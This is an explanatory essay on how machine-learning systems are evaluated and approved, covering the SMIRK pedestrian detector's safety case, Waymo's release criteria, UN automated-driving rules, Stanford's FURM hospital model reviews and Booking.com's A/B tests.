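| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The second network, the "guard", rejects unfamiliar inputs. Without it, the detector raised twice as many false alarms as the limit allows, and four times as many in the developers' own earlier test. The developers had adjusted the detector to meet the limit on their development data, where the only object besides people was a cylinder. The later tests added cones, spheres, cubes and pyramids, and the detector classified some of them as people.

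Some of the other false alarms were detections of real children. A detection counted as correct only if the detector's box and the correct box shared at least half of the total area they covered, and the detector's box often fitted distant children badly. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for such a child would still be right, so this metric is stricter than the hazard requires.

The first row of the table understates the detector's performance because its percentage includes images with no pedestrian to find. The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one when it ran on its own, and in 98.0% with the guard.

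### A guard against unfamiliar inputs

The guard is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this with the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The software measures the difference as

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a value in the original image, $x'_i$ the matching value in the rebuilt one, and $n$ the number of values. If the error exceeds 0.004, the guard rejects the image and the car doesn't brake. The developers first gave the guard the whole camera image, but the background swamped the differences between a person and a cone. They got better results with only the part inside the detector's box. Even then, the guard couldn't reliably tell people from cylinders at close range, so they switched it off for anything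 nearer than 10 meters.

In the final test, the guard rejected every geometric shape and brought false alarms well below the limit, but it also rejected people. The number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 meters rose from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses were within 50 meters, where a car has less time to brake.

Nearly all of them involved the road worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images, and with the guard it missed him in 2,600, or 3.8%. For the woman in business clothes, the misses rose from 74 to 87, or 0.13% of her images. Borg and colleagues label these groups "male" and "female", but each contains a single figure, so clothing may explain the difference better than sex. The guard was trained on three people in casual or business clothes, and the road worker may have looked too different from them.

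If so, the guard worked as designed, and the problem is in the requirements. One requires the detector to reject inputs unlike the training data, while another requires it to find pedestrians regardless of their appearance. The two conflict when a pedestrian wears unfamiliar clothes. The developers also made each rejection permanent, so once the guard rejects a pedestrian, the system ignores that person for the rest of the approach.

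This probably explains the last row of the table, since a permanent rejection turns one miss into a series. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences. Borg and colleagues tested against a limit of 3%, observed 2.3%, and concluded that the system met all its requirements. The detector meets the written 1% limit only without the guard, but then it fails the false-alarm limit, so neither version meets all the project's original requirements.

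No requirement limits the difference in misses between the road worker and the woman. The project gave fairness a high priority, but its fairness requirements concern the data, which must adequately represent men, women and different ages. The requirement to find people regardless of appearance has no numerical limit of its own. To prevent a thirtyfold difference in misses, an approver would have needed a limit for each group.

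### Simulated drives

The researchers also tested the complete system in the simulator, because good results on separate images don't guarantee that the car brakes in time. Six factors, including the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The researchers chose 25 that together include every pair of values from different factors at least once, for example a child with a fast car. This catches problems that two factors cause together, but can miss those that need three. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes, and they repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

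The system braked in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 meters away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 meters per second. The system passed anyway because the requirement is to brake, and no braking system can prevent every collision.

Four of the 25 scenarios included the road worker, and the car stopped for him every time. This is weak evidence that the guard's rejections don't matter, because a system that failed on one approach in ten would still pass all four scenarios about 66% of the time.

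The simulator also limits what the other tests can show. Hardly anything moves in it except clouds and whatever the researchers add, and all the shapes have the same simplified radar signal. A guard that rejects cones and pyramids might not reject a deer, a pram or a poster of a person.

### How AMLAS organizes the evidence

A list of test results doesn't explain why anyone should consider a system safe. A *safety case* does this by connecting claims to evidence through explicit arguments. SMIRK's follows a method called AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York. It has six stages, and together they produce 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence:

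1. *Scope.* Developers describe the system, its surroundings and the hazards that the model must help to control.
2. *Requirements.* They turn the hazards into requirements for the model and check that these make sense. For SMIRK, reviewers from the participating organizations inspected the specification and added two requirements on pedestrians' size and appearance.
3. *Data.* They show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
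4. *Learning.* They train the model and test it themselves.
5. *Verification.* They test it on data that played no part in development.
6. *Deployment.* They put the model into the complete system and test that, keeping a record of the errors to expect.

The overall claim for SMIRK is that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements in the stated conditions. A reader who doubts this can trace the claim to a particular test. To support the claim that the data is balanced, Borg and colleagues compare the dataset with Swedish accident statistics. Children and young adults made up 12% of the people in fatal accidents and 12.5% of the pedestrians in the dataset. But the 12.5% is for the whole dataset, and the part used for training contained no children. A reader can find this gap because Borg and colleagues published both the argument and how they divided the data.

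AMLAS can't be used to show that the safety requirements are right, because it assumes that an earlier analysis of the whole system has established them correctly. Even an excellent safety case could therefore support a badly chosen threshold. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the method's safety requirements as always based on performance and robustness. Developers who also want to assess fairness have to add it, as SMIRK's developers did.

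International standards leave similar decisions to developers. ISO 26262, the established standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, but a detector can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448 addresses such dangers. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote and was published in December 2024. According to Borg and colleagues, such standards set high-level requirements, and each developer must work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

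### Waymo's twelve criteria for a new release

SMIRK's safety case covers one component. A driverless taxi needs software for every part of driving, and its developers keep changing it. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain how Waymo decides whether to approve a new version. The approval covers a particular combination of hardware and software for a particular deployment. It depends on twelve criteria:

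| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Possible causes of harm, their probability and worst plausible severity, and tests of the countermeasures |
| Cybersecurity | How difficult each known weakness is to exploit, and how much harm an attack could do |
| Verification and validation | Test results for the written requirements, and the risk from any that lack a pass |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
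| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowdowns and cars that staff must retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of compliance in real or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
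| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new kinds turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Unresolved problems above "very low" risk, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Dangers found in cars already in service, and the response to them |

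Some of these criteria measure the driving, and others check whether people have finished necessary work, such as analyzing hazards or fixing bugs. The criterion for collision avoidance is the most similar to SMIRK's numerical requirements. For this criterion, Waymo compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. The comparison covers groups of scenarios, each with its own minimum score, so good results with cars that run red lights can't make up for bad results with cyclists who swerve.

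The criterion for predicted collision risk combines data on collisions and near-collisions from tests and past operations with simulations of how those events could have gone differently. For example, if a car in front brakes hard and the taxi stops just in time, a simulation can show whether the new version would also have stopped in time.

The criterion for impeded progress keeps developers from meeting the other criteria simply by making the software overly cautious. Software that stopped whenever it was uncertain would cause few frontal collisions, but it would make little progress and could block traffic beside a fast road. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that excessive caution sacrifices mobility, so developers have to balance safety and mobility.

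### Who approves the release, and with what limits

At Waymo, each evaluation method has an owner, an expert who proposes targets and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board makes the decision. The Board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower a target once a release has missed it.

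The board doesn't add the results into a total score. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator rarely makes the risk unreasonable. But a single event can block a deployment, and this has happened. The board's approval therefore relies on judgment much more than SMIRK's list of limits does.

The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It decides which conditions the cars may drive in, such as how dense the fog can be, and how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet. It also sets a maximum number of miles and divides those miles among cities. A release might get fewer miles in a city with heavier rain, where its performance is less certain.

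At Waymo, certified safety experts who didn't develop or carry out the evaluation methods lead a separate team that writes the safety case. Another reviewer checks it for bias. These people have some of the independence that bank regulators expect of a validator, but they all work inside the company, and Favarò and colleagues don't describe them as having the power to stop a release.

The paper leaves out the targets and quantitative benchmarks. For example, one criterion prioritizes dangerous situations by their frequency, but its threshold is given as "X%". The paper also gives no results for any actual release, though it cites other Waymo publications with examples of how the company sets some targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which metrics to use and then on minimum values. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the industry has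 no consensus on how to determine readiness.

That is a fair reason not to present Waymo's thresholds as a standard for everyone, but a weaker reason to keep them private, since other companies could learn from a threshold without adopting it. A reader can compare SMIRK's written limit of 1% with the 3% in the test, and can discover that the guard rejects the road worker. Because Waymo keeps its thresholds private, people outside the company couldn't find a similar mistake from its criteria.

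Waymo's paper, on the other hand, covers matters that don't arise for a demonstrator, such as cybersecurity, the speed of a rollout and what happens when a problem appears on the road. A company that copied SMIRK's safety case would still have to decide these. Anyone approving driving software needs both kinds of publication, and neither project has produced both.

### Crashes too rare to count

A more basic objection is that no amount of simulation and past driving can establish how often a new release will kill someone. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If a release has the same rate $r$, the probability that it drives $m$ miles without a death is $e^{-rm}$. For a clean record to be convincing at the usual 95% level, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires

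$$m \ge \frac{3}{r} = 300\text{ million miles}.$$

Even this would show only that the release is no worse than human drivers. If it were 20% better, demonstrating the improvement would take more than 5 billion miles. The largest comparison with human drivers that Favarò and colleagues cite, from 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo has grown since then and served the public in ten US cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). But each new version changes the software, so someone has to judge how many of the old miles still count as evidence for the new version.

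Simulation can provide any number of test miles, but only with events that its designers thought of or took from recorded driving. The choice of simulator can also affect the results. In earlier work that Borg and colleagues cite, very similar tests in two simulators sometimes produced considerably different outcomes.

Favarò and colleagues reply that nobody should rely on one method. They reject the choice between overall crash statistics and tests of individual situations, and want approvers to use both. The reasoning becomes clearer if one splits the risk into parts:

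$$\text{rate of serious harm} = \sum_i (\text{frequency of situation } i)\times(\text{probability of serious harm in situation } i).$$

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 2 million miles. Developers can estimate roughly how often this happens from ordinary driving, then simulate it thousands of times to find out how the software reacts. They can learn a good deal about rare fatal crashes this way before one happens.

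The sum includes only situations on the list, though, so it could miss a new kind of danger. This is why Waymo's high-severity criterion includes the rate at which new dangerous situations turn up. The paper gives no formula, but one could use the standard Good–Turing estimate. If a log of 400 serious conflicts contains 12 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next conflict will be of an unseen kind is about 12 in 400, or 3%. The estimate doesn't show how the software would handle such a conflict.

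The limit on miles reduces the harm from dangers that remain unknown. Suppose a release is five times as deadly as human drivers, but nobody has detected this. Over 300 million miles, it would kill an expected 15 people. If the board allows only 10 million miles before reviewing the results, the expected number of deaths is 0.5, and near-collisions may reveal the problem earlier.

The objection is right that these methods can't prove a low death rate in advance. The reply still justifies a limited release if the limits are strict and staff notice problems quickly. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo's limits are strict enough, because the paper doesn't give the mileage limits either. Near-collisions may also be a poor warning of some dangers. For example, software could become better at avoiding scrapes in car parks but worse at judging a motorcycle's speed.

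### How much risk regulators accept

Engineers usually define risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Safety then means the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so some risk remains acceptable. Nolte and colleagues examined how European rules apply this idea in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that can hand control back to a driver, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to the vehicle's occupants and other road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle.

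This comparison is open to interpretation. Suppose all human drivers average three injury crashes per million miles, and careful ones average two. A release that averages 2.5 is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. The wording fits the stricter comparison, with careful drivers, better. Waymo's model of an attentive driver is similar to that standard, but Favarò and colleagues don't specify whether their human benchmark for collision rates represents careful drivers or all drivers.

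A release that improves safety overall can also make some people less safe. If it prevented 30 injuries to passengers but caused 10 more to pedestrians, total injuries would fall while the risk to pedestrians rose. Nolte and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Koopman and Widen argue that net harm is too narrow a definition of the risk from automated vehicles. Waymo's separate criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people could reveal such a shift, but the board would still have to decide whether to accept it.

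On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and record safety data. Manufacturers must submit to audits of how they manage safety, show that their simulators are credible, and keep monitoring vehicles after approval.

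The forum adopted two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. Both require a safety case, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explained before the vote. Under the UN Regulation, a government approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the Global Technical Regulation, a designated assessor reviews it, depending on the country. Both instruments therefore require a review by someone outside the company, which Waymo's internal process doesn't include.

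The rules still don't give that reviewer a simple threshold. In March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A proposed text for the accompanying guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they define a competent and careful driver. They may use a driver model, a set of expected behaviors, or both, and no approach is presumed better.

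This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it lets a manufacturer help choose the standard for its own product. A reviewer would need to question the choice of reference driver before looking at the results, since almost any software would look safe compared with a weak enough driver.

The UN Regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, from the treaty's administrative committee on July 28, and will treat it as adopted after six months unless enough countries object. This matches the January 2027 start date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United States belongs to the treaty behind the other instrument, the Global Technical Regulation, but American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the vote didn't change this. According to NHTSA's *Proposal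 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the rules into national law, and can notify the forum if it decides it cannot do so.

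## Hospital models: whether a correct prediction can be acted on

A hospital model usually just draws attention to a patient, whereas driving software acts on its own predictions within a fraction of a second. The patient benefits only if a nurse or doctor then has time to do something useful. Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, therefore looks at staffing as well as accuracy before it adopts a model, in a review it calls a FURM assessment, for "fair, useful and reliable models".

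*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six assessments and attaches the reports on one model, with confidential figures removed. The model screens for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation if doctors find it late.

### The three stages

Stage 1 is about whether the idea is worth pursuing, and it can start before anyone has trained a model. It has four parts:

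- *Problem and stakeholders.* The clinician, researcher or vendor who proposes the model explains the problem, and the assessors draw a diagram of who would receive each prediction and what they would do with it. In the artery-disease proposal, patients with a high predicted risk get a quick test of blood flow to the legs and, if necessary, see a specialist.
- *Simulated usefulness.* Software called APLUS sends simulated patients through this diagram, with limits on how many people each member of staff can see.
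- *Financial projection.* Analysts estimate costs and revenue over several years. For artery disease, much of the expected profit came from testing people who turned out to be healthy, so the hospital would earn money from some of the model's mistakes. The assessors warned that insurers might object.
- *Ethics review.* Interviewers look for conflicts between what developers, clinicians and patients want. One aim of the artery-disease project was to miss fewer cases among women and non-white patients, but most of the patients it would reach were white. The reviewers doubted that there would be enough others to measure benefits and harms.

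The simulation needs a value for each outcome. The assessors gave a healthy person a value of 1, someone with untreated moderate disease 0.85, someone with the disease who takes medication 0.90, and a healthy person who takes the medication unnecessarily 0.95. These values multiply a person's remaining years, so for someone with 20 years to live, a difference of 0.05 is worth one healthy year. On this scale, medicating a healthy person does as much harm as medicating a patient with moderate disease does good. The result is the share of the possible benefit that the hospital would actually achieve:

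$$\text{achieved share}=\frac{U_{\text{limited staff}}-U_{\text{no treatment}}}{U_{\text{unlimited staff}}-U_{\text{no treatment}}},$$

where each $U$ is the average value per patient.

In Stage 2, the assessors work out how to connect the model to the hospital's records and name people to be responsible for its budget, clinical use and software. In Stage 3, they plan how to deploy and monitor the model. The first step is a *silent deployment*, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody sees its output. Staff then begin to act on the predictions, ideally for only a random half of patients at first, so that the hospital can compare the two halves.

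The artery-disease model is difficult to monitor because it predicts diagnoses up to a year ahead, so its full accuracy is always a year out of date. The plan is to track its inputs, its outputs and the cases that doctors confirm early, and to review the model if any of these changes by more than one standard deviation. This limit seems loose. If the patients' average age is 65 and the standard deviation is 10 years, the average would have to reach 75 before a change in age alone led to a review.

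### Two of six proposals went forward

A committee of senior leaders reads the reports each month and decides which projects to support. By the time Callahan and colleagues wrote their paper, two of the six projects had moved toward use.

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Expected to pay for itself | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral artery disease | About 1,400 | Yes | Went forward |
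| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Yes | Went forward |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries on existing scans | About 5,800 | Yes | Did not go forward, no reason given |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | Needed full-time nurses for too few patients |
| Finding heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | No | Too few patients to justify the cost |
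| Detecting sepsis that begins in hospital | About 2,700 | No | Missed cases cost too much compared with the benefit of those found |

Only the sepsis decision depended directly on the model's errors. The explanations for the other two decisions are about the number of patients and the cost of helping them. The cancer proposal could become affordable if it covered more types of cancer. A project that loses money can go ahead only if someone agrees to cover the loss.

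It makes sense to favor projects that reach many patients when every model costs a lot to install, but the number of patients doesn't measure how much each one benefits. Faster treatment of 150 heart attacks might do more good than better paperwork for 35,000 people. The documentation tool went forward even though the ethics reviewers warned that it could increase patients' bills.

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, which proposes a numerical test for language models in public health, criticizes FURM for making decisions without standardized criteria or a specific performance test. The objection is fair, because the committee could set a threshold for each project before it sees the results, as Waymo's Safety Board does for its releases. A single threshold for all projects is unlikely to suit both sepsis and billing codes.

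### A hundred flags and twenty appointments

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 50 of them need an urgent review today. Two models each flag 100 patients, but staff have time to see only 20.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 patients | 93% | 91% |
| Flagged patients who need a review | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Of the 20 with the highest scores | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

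Model C is more accurate, but staff who start with the highest scores would reach six more patients who need help each day if they used model D. The relevant metric is *precision at K*, the share of the top $K$ patients who need help. With $K=20$, it is 50% for model C and 80% for model D. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, a review of models for health records, recommends such metrics because the usual ones assume that staff can act on any number of predictions.

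Model D is better only if staff follow the ranking. If they see flagged patients in order of arrival, and that order is unrelated to risk, about eight of the 20 patients they see will need help if the hospital uses model C, and about six if it uses model D. An approver therefore has to know how staff will choose patients from the list.

A later step in care may also limit how many patients get help. Suppose every patient who needs help must see a specialist, who has eight appointments a day. Staff would find 10 such patients a day with model C and 16 with model D, but only eight could see the specialist either way. Paying for model D, or for more staff to review its flags, would help no more patients unless the hospital also added specialist appointments.

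The artery-disease simulation had a similar result. When a specialist could see two patients a day, the benefit stopped growing once nurses reviewed about three a day, however many the model flagged. The three candidate models also produced similar benefits when nurses worked from the top of the ranking. This may be why the Stage 2 plan specified a random forest even though a deep-learning model had done best overall in the simulation, but the report gives no reason for the choice.

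The assessors also simulated sending alerts to doctors instead of nurses. Doctors had to read more than 40% of the alerts for the deep-learning model to do better than flagging every patient. If they ignored most alerts, few patients reached the specialist, so there was less need to choose between them. These results depend on generous assumptions, including that nurses never overlook a prediction and that the specialist always chooses the best treatment.

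Limited capacity affects fairness too. If 30 of the 100 flagged patients speak little English but only one of them is in the top 20, the model could pass a bias test on all 100 even though almost none of those 30 would get an appointment. The hospital needs to check the group that staff will see.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (2022) describes how Stanford researchers compared two models for identifying patients who should discuss their wishes for care near the end of life. One model was their own, and the other came from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. The researchers couldn't wait years to see who died, so they asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, and checked the models' predictions against the answers.

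| | Stanford's model | Epic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital medicine: share of relevant patients found | 69% | 20% |
| Hospital medicine: share of all patients flagged | 38% | 11% |
| Inpatient oncology: share of relevant patients found | 89% | 27% |
| Inpatient oncology: share of all patients flagged | 75% | 21% |

For both models, at least 76% of the flags were correct in every setting. Stanford's model found far more of the relevant patients, but it flagged three-quarters of the patients on the oncology ward. If staff had time to talk to only one patient in five, much of that advantage would disappear, and the choice would depend on which model ranked the most suitable patients first. Neither model performed differently by sex alone, but both found a smaller share of the relevant patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other".

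### What staff did with the predictions

Stanford has since added a step before FURM that sorts proposals by risk. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, Nigam Shah, who helped develop FURM, gives transcribing Zoom meetings as an example of a use that wouldn't need it. Exempting such tools seems sensible, because full reviews take a lot of staff time. But Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* still tells patients that the hospital assesses every new AI tool with FURM, which is too broad if some tools are exempt.

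The ethics review has become more thorough since the artery-disease case, when reviewers interviewed only the project's designers. They now speak to eight to ten people for each tool, including users and patients, and aim to finish within 30 days, according to *Our Process* by HEAL-AI, the Stanford group that carries out these reviews. A standing panel of patients also discusses questions such as how to balance false alarms against missed cases. The group says it sometimes helps the hospital turn a tool down.

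Stanford has also broadened what counts as a benefit. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), its chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, distinguishes "hard" value, such as revenue or shorter hospital stays, from "soft" value. Software that writes notes during appointments has soft value because doctors can give patients better attention, even though they don't see more of them.

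*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether staff act on predictions. It describes seven automated tasks in which a language model reads patients' records. One task looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions they rated, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice care. If the ratings are typical, 100 suggestions lead to about 16 referrals. Another task looks for surgical patients who may need extra care from other hospital doctors. Clinicians agreed with 78% of those suggestions, and the other doctors saw half of the confirmed patients, or about 39 of every 100 suggested.

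A patient may be suitable for hospice care but not want it, so the difference isn't necessarily waste. But an approver who saw only the 81% would greatly overestimate how often the tool changes a patient's care. A low agreement rate can also be acceptable. For a tool that looks for infections after surgery, the target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of its suggestions, because the hospital would rather check nine false alarms than miss an infection.

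Stanford also gave clinicians a chat tool that answers questions about a patient's record. In a pilot, each summary contained an average of 2.49 statements that the record didn't support, as judged by another language model. Senior leaders approved a wider release in August 2025, and clinicians had to watch a training video that stressed checking the answers. After the release the average was 2.33. Shah and colleagues don't give a threshold that the summaries had to meet.

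Shah and colleagues estimate that the tool could save $2.2 million a year, assuming that each of about 300 questions a day saves a doctor ten minutes. If checking an answer takes four of those minutes, the saving falls to $1.3 million. They also acknowledge that the saved time often comes in fragments too short for other work. They worry that users will check less as they get used to the tool, which would save more time but let more errors through. The tool had over 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to the Shah Lab.

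### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Stanford is unusual in having a team for this work. Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 79% had models from the company that supplied their health-record software, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

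In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals that used models tested for accuracy and 74% for bias, up slightly from 80% and 73% in 2023. These figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The share that tested most or all of their models rose more, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

Almost all of that progress was in hospitals that belong to larger systems. Among them, the share testing most or all models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76%, while among independent hospitals it went from 44% to 41%. In 2024, 62% of system hospitals and 31% of independent hospitals tested most or all models for bias.

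These are hospitals' own answers, and about half of those invited in 2024 responded. A "test" could be a careful study or a single calculation. A hospital could also answer yes if its health system had tested the model on patients at another site. A model can also pass tests of accuracy and bias in a hospital where staff don't have time to act on its predictions.

### What a device clearance establishes

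A regulator's review of a product may not remove a hospital's need to test it locally. In the United States, most AI medical devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. Clearance therefore means that the regulator has reviewed the manufacturer's evidence for a stated use and allowed the product to be sold for that use.

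Regulatory clearance doesn't establish how well the device will work with the hospital's own patients, equipment and staff. A cleared device might detect 90% of the people with a disease and correctly rule it out in 90% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it would find 90 cases and raise 90 false alarms, so half of its alarms would be right. In a general clinic where only 10 of every 1,000 have it, the device would find nine cases and raise 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in 12 would be right. The device's error rates are the same in both clinics, but staff in the general clinic would do far more work for each patient they help.

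Clearance also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice if a model's performance gets worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the regulator. They want hospitals to use statistical tests that can detect changes with few confirmed diagnoses, which would suit the artery-disease model with its one-year delay. Many other models don't need clearance, because US law generally doesn't treat billing or scheduling software as a medical device.

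### Whether smaller hospitals can afford it

Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into a hospital's work costs over $200,000. At that price, turning down four of six proposals could save around $800,000, so a review may well pay for itself in a large system. But the team could complete only one stage of one assessment a month, so a model that goes through all three stages takes three months of the team's time. A small hospital that buys one or two models can't spread the cost of such a team.

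The ethics reviews are expensive to develop too. Stanford researchers received $1 million to turn theirs into a method other organizations could use, according to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. The hospitals that can't afford local tests may also need them most. Paige Nong, who led the Health Affairs study, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy "off the shelf" products, which may not reflect their patients' needs.

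One response is to share the materials. The APLUS software is free, and HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers sample ethics reports and templates, although it lists several of the most practical guides as "coming soon". With these materials, a hospital doesn't have to invent a method, but somebody still has to conduct the interviews and run the simulations.

Another proposal, made in 2024 by researchers from Stanford and elsewhere, is a national network of *assurance laboratories* that would test health models for many hospitals. This would help small hospitals, which have too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely, however much money they spend. If a hospital has seen 20 cases of a disease and the model found 16, the model's true detection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A laboratory could get a much narrower range by combining cases from 50 similar hospitals,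 but it wouldn't know how many nurses each hospital has on duty to act on the predictions.

Vendors could also disclose more. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists disclosing the data and methods behind a model as a best practice. A hospital with mostly elderly rural patients could then see whether the developers had tested the model on similar patients. Disclosure costs little for the hospital, but the hospital has to trust the vendor's figures and have someone who can interpret them. Nong and colleagues recommend public technical support and training programs, which could supply some of that expertise.

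None of these replies removes the need for local work, but checking whether staff have the capacity to act on predictions is probably the cheapest part of it. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* (2026) advises emergency physicians to find the exact point at which a recommendation would reach them and judge whether they could act on it given their staffing and waiting times. A small hospital can do this before it pays for any testing. If the vendor then agrees to a silent trial, a nurse can review the 20 highest-ranked patients each day for a month and record how many needed help that they weren't already getting. The trial could show that the model mostly flags patients whom staff are already treating, but it wouldn't measure rare errors or small differences between groups.

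## A travel site that approves models by experiment

A travel website can test a new model within weeks by giving it to half of its visitors and counting bookings, whereas a hospital may wait a year to learn whether a model's predictions were right. In such an *A/B test*, software assigns visitors at random to the old or the new version, so a difference in bookings too large to be chance must come from the change. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, reports that Booking.com judged about 150 models with these tests and found that raising a model's offline score often brought no extra bookings.

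### Higher scores, no extra bookings

The researchers, all from Booking.com, compared 23 pairs of models. In each pair, one model had proved its value in an A/B test and the other was a possible replacement. They calculated how much the replacement changed an offline metric and a business metric, such as the *conversion rate*, the share of visitors who book. The offline metric was AUC for models that separate classes and *mean reciprocal rank* for models that order a list. Mean reciprocal rank gives each list 1 point if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages the points.

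Most replacements did better offline, but the correlation between offline gains and business gains was −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article about the study. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation. With only 23 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.33, so a modest positive relation is still possible. The sample probably also leaves out very weak candidates, since a company has little reason to test a model on customers after terrible offline results. So the study doesn't show that offline evaluation is worthless, and the description of offline performance in one of its headings as "just a health check" seems about right.

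Adding a model in the first place usually did pay. Booking.com's machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons why later improvements often didn't:

- *The value runs out.* A model may already have won most of the bookings it can.
- *Few visitors get anything different.* Suppose the old model is right for 80% of visitors, and the new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones for another 5%. The two differ for only 15% of visitors, an example that Motohashi explains in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019). If those visitors book 2% more often, total bookings rise by only about 0.3%.
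- *Accuracy can be unsettling.* Visitors may dislike a site that guesses too much about them.
- *The model improves on a proxy.* A proxy is a metric that stands in for the real goal because it is easier to measure.

Developers often use clicks as a proxy for bookings because clicks are far more common. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them, presumably to compare them, but having so many options reduced bookings. Suppose 1,000 visitors used to click 300 times and make 40 bookings, and now click 360 times and make 38. A developer who measured only clicks would report a 20% gain, although bookings had fallen by 5%.

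Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi gave two further reasons in *Learning to Match* (2018). The test data may leave out some of the people the model will run for, for example by including those who booked but not those who just browsed. Also, some features of the site need only a roughly correct model, so extra accuracy adds little.

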